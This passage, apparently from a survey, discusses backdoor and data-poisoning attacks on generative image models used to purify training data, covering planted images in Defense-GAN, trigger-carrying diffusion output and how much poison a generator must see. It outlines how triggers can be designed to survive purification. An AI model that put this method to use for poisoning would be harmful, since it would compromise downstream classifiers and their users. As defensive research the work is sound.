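One planted picture poses little danger to a defender who draws random images, since it will almost never appear unless the attacker can control or predict the random numbers. Projection is more vulnerable, because Defense-GAN's search for the nearest generated image is almost the same procedure as the directed search. If an attacker plants a picture of a 7 that the classifier labels as a 1, and someone submits that picture, the search may find its code and return it unchanged. Rawat and colleagues did not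 test this. An attacker may not need to plant anything, since the attacks on Defense-GAN found misclassified pictures in the range of an unpoisoned generator.

### Generators that put the trigger in every picture

A backdoor can also affect the generator's everyday output. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, added a trigger to every training image of one class, left the labels correct, and trained a diffusion model on the result. When a user prompts the model with the ordinary name of that class, it produces normal-looking images that contain the trigger. A classifier trained on these images learns the backdoor, although nobody has tampered with the user's own data or training process.

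On CIFAR-10, with a diffusion model trained from scratch, the trigger then fooled the classifier between about 60% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on which of five triggers the researchers used. Planting the backdoor in a pretrained model was much harder. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images with one of the existing triggers, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues give three reasons: the model has already learned from a vast collection of ordinary pictures, its autoencoder loses fine detail, and its denoising steps treat faint patterns as noise to remove. The last two also help explain why purifiers work.

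They then designed a trigger to survive this smoothing. They optimised it to fool a classifier with or without blurring, and averaged it over many images to give the model a single pattern to learn. They also changed the fine-tuning loss to separate pictures with the trigger from those without it. They report that these changes made fine-tuning a practical attack that needs few resources. An attacker could try the same approach on a purifier for training data, since the poisons used to test PureVQ-GAN were not designed to survive its reconstruction.

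### Trusting one model instead of many images

Replacing suspect images with generated ones means the defender must trust one model and its training data instead of many samples. De-Pois does something similar on a smaller scale by relying on a trusted set. This can be worthwhile because nobody can examine 50,000 images closely, but a defender can get a single model from a known publisher, check that the file is unaltered and run the inspections above. Someone who poisoned a collection of truck photographs is also unlikely to have tampered with a public diffusion model for butterflies. An unrelated model of this kind protected CIFAR-10 in the PureGen experiments.

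But a compromised generator can do much more damage. An attacker who alters 500 images in a CIFAR-10 pool reaches at most a tenth of one class, whereas a backdoored generator used to replace the whole class can put the trigger in all 5,000 images. Checking the model file proves only that it is the one the publisher released, and the publisher may not know that the model was trained on poisoned data.

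The generated images also need protection. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) considers an attacker who adds a trigger to some of the images after an unpoisoned generator has made them. Inspecting the generator would not reveal the attack.

### How much poison a generator has to see

A defender who distrusts downloaded models can train the generator or purifier on the pool itself, but it may then learn the poison as part of the distribution. A purifier that has learned a trigger as a normal feature of frogs might leave it in place, or even add it to clean images of frogs. PureVQ-GAN relies on the usual reply that 1% poison is too little for the model to learn.

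Some evidence supports this reply. Rawat and colleagues also tried adding copies of their target picture to a GAN's training set. The generator reproduced the picture reasonably well only when the copies made up at least 10% of the set, and at that level training was unstable and the backdoor was easy to notice. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) likewise notes that existing backdoor attacks on generative models needed some control over the training process, though it proposes an attack that works through the training data alone.

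The 10% figure may not apply to faint poisons. A frog with a faint pattern is nearly an ordinary frog, so it is easier for a generator to produce than a devil's face, which is unlike anything in CIFAR-10. But the faint pattern also contributes less to the loss, so training does less to make the generator reproduce it.

This reply is much weaker when a larger share of the data is poisoned. Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch with the standard loss, so the poisoned data alone was enough to plant the backdoor. Their poison covered all of one class, which is 10% of CIFAR-10, while the 1% in PureVQ-GAN's tests can cover at most a tenth of a class. It is unclear at what share between 1% and 10% a generator starts to learn the backdoor, and this may depend on the trigger and the model. Their generator also creates new images, whereas a purifier rebuilds existing ones and may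 have a bottleneck that removes the trigger pattern.

The closest evidence on purifiers is mixed. In the PureGen experiments, strong triggers in the purifier's own training data weakened the energy-based model's protection but not the diffusion model's. A small share of poisoned images may still be unsafe in a large pool, because the number of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their share among the reference images in the Mendata experiments. At one per cent, a pool of 50,000 images contains 500 examples of the pattern, and a pool of five million contains 50,000.
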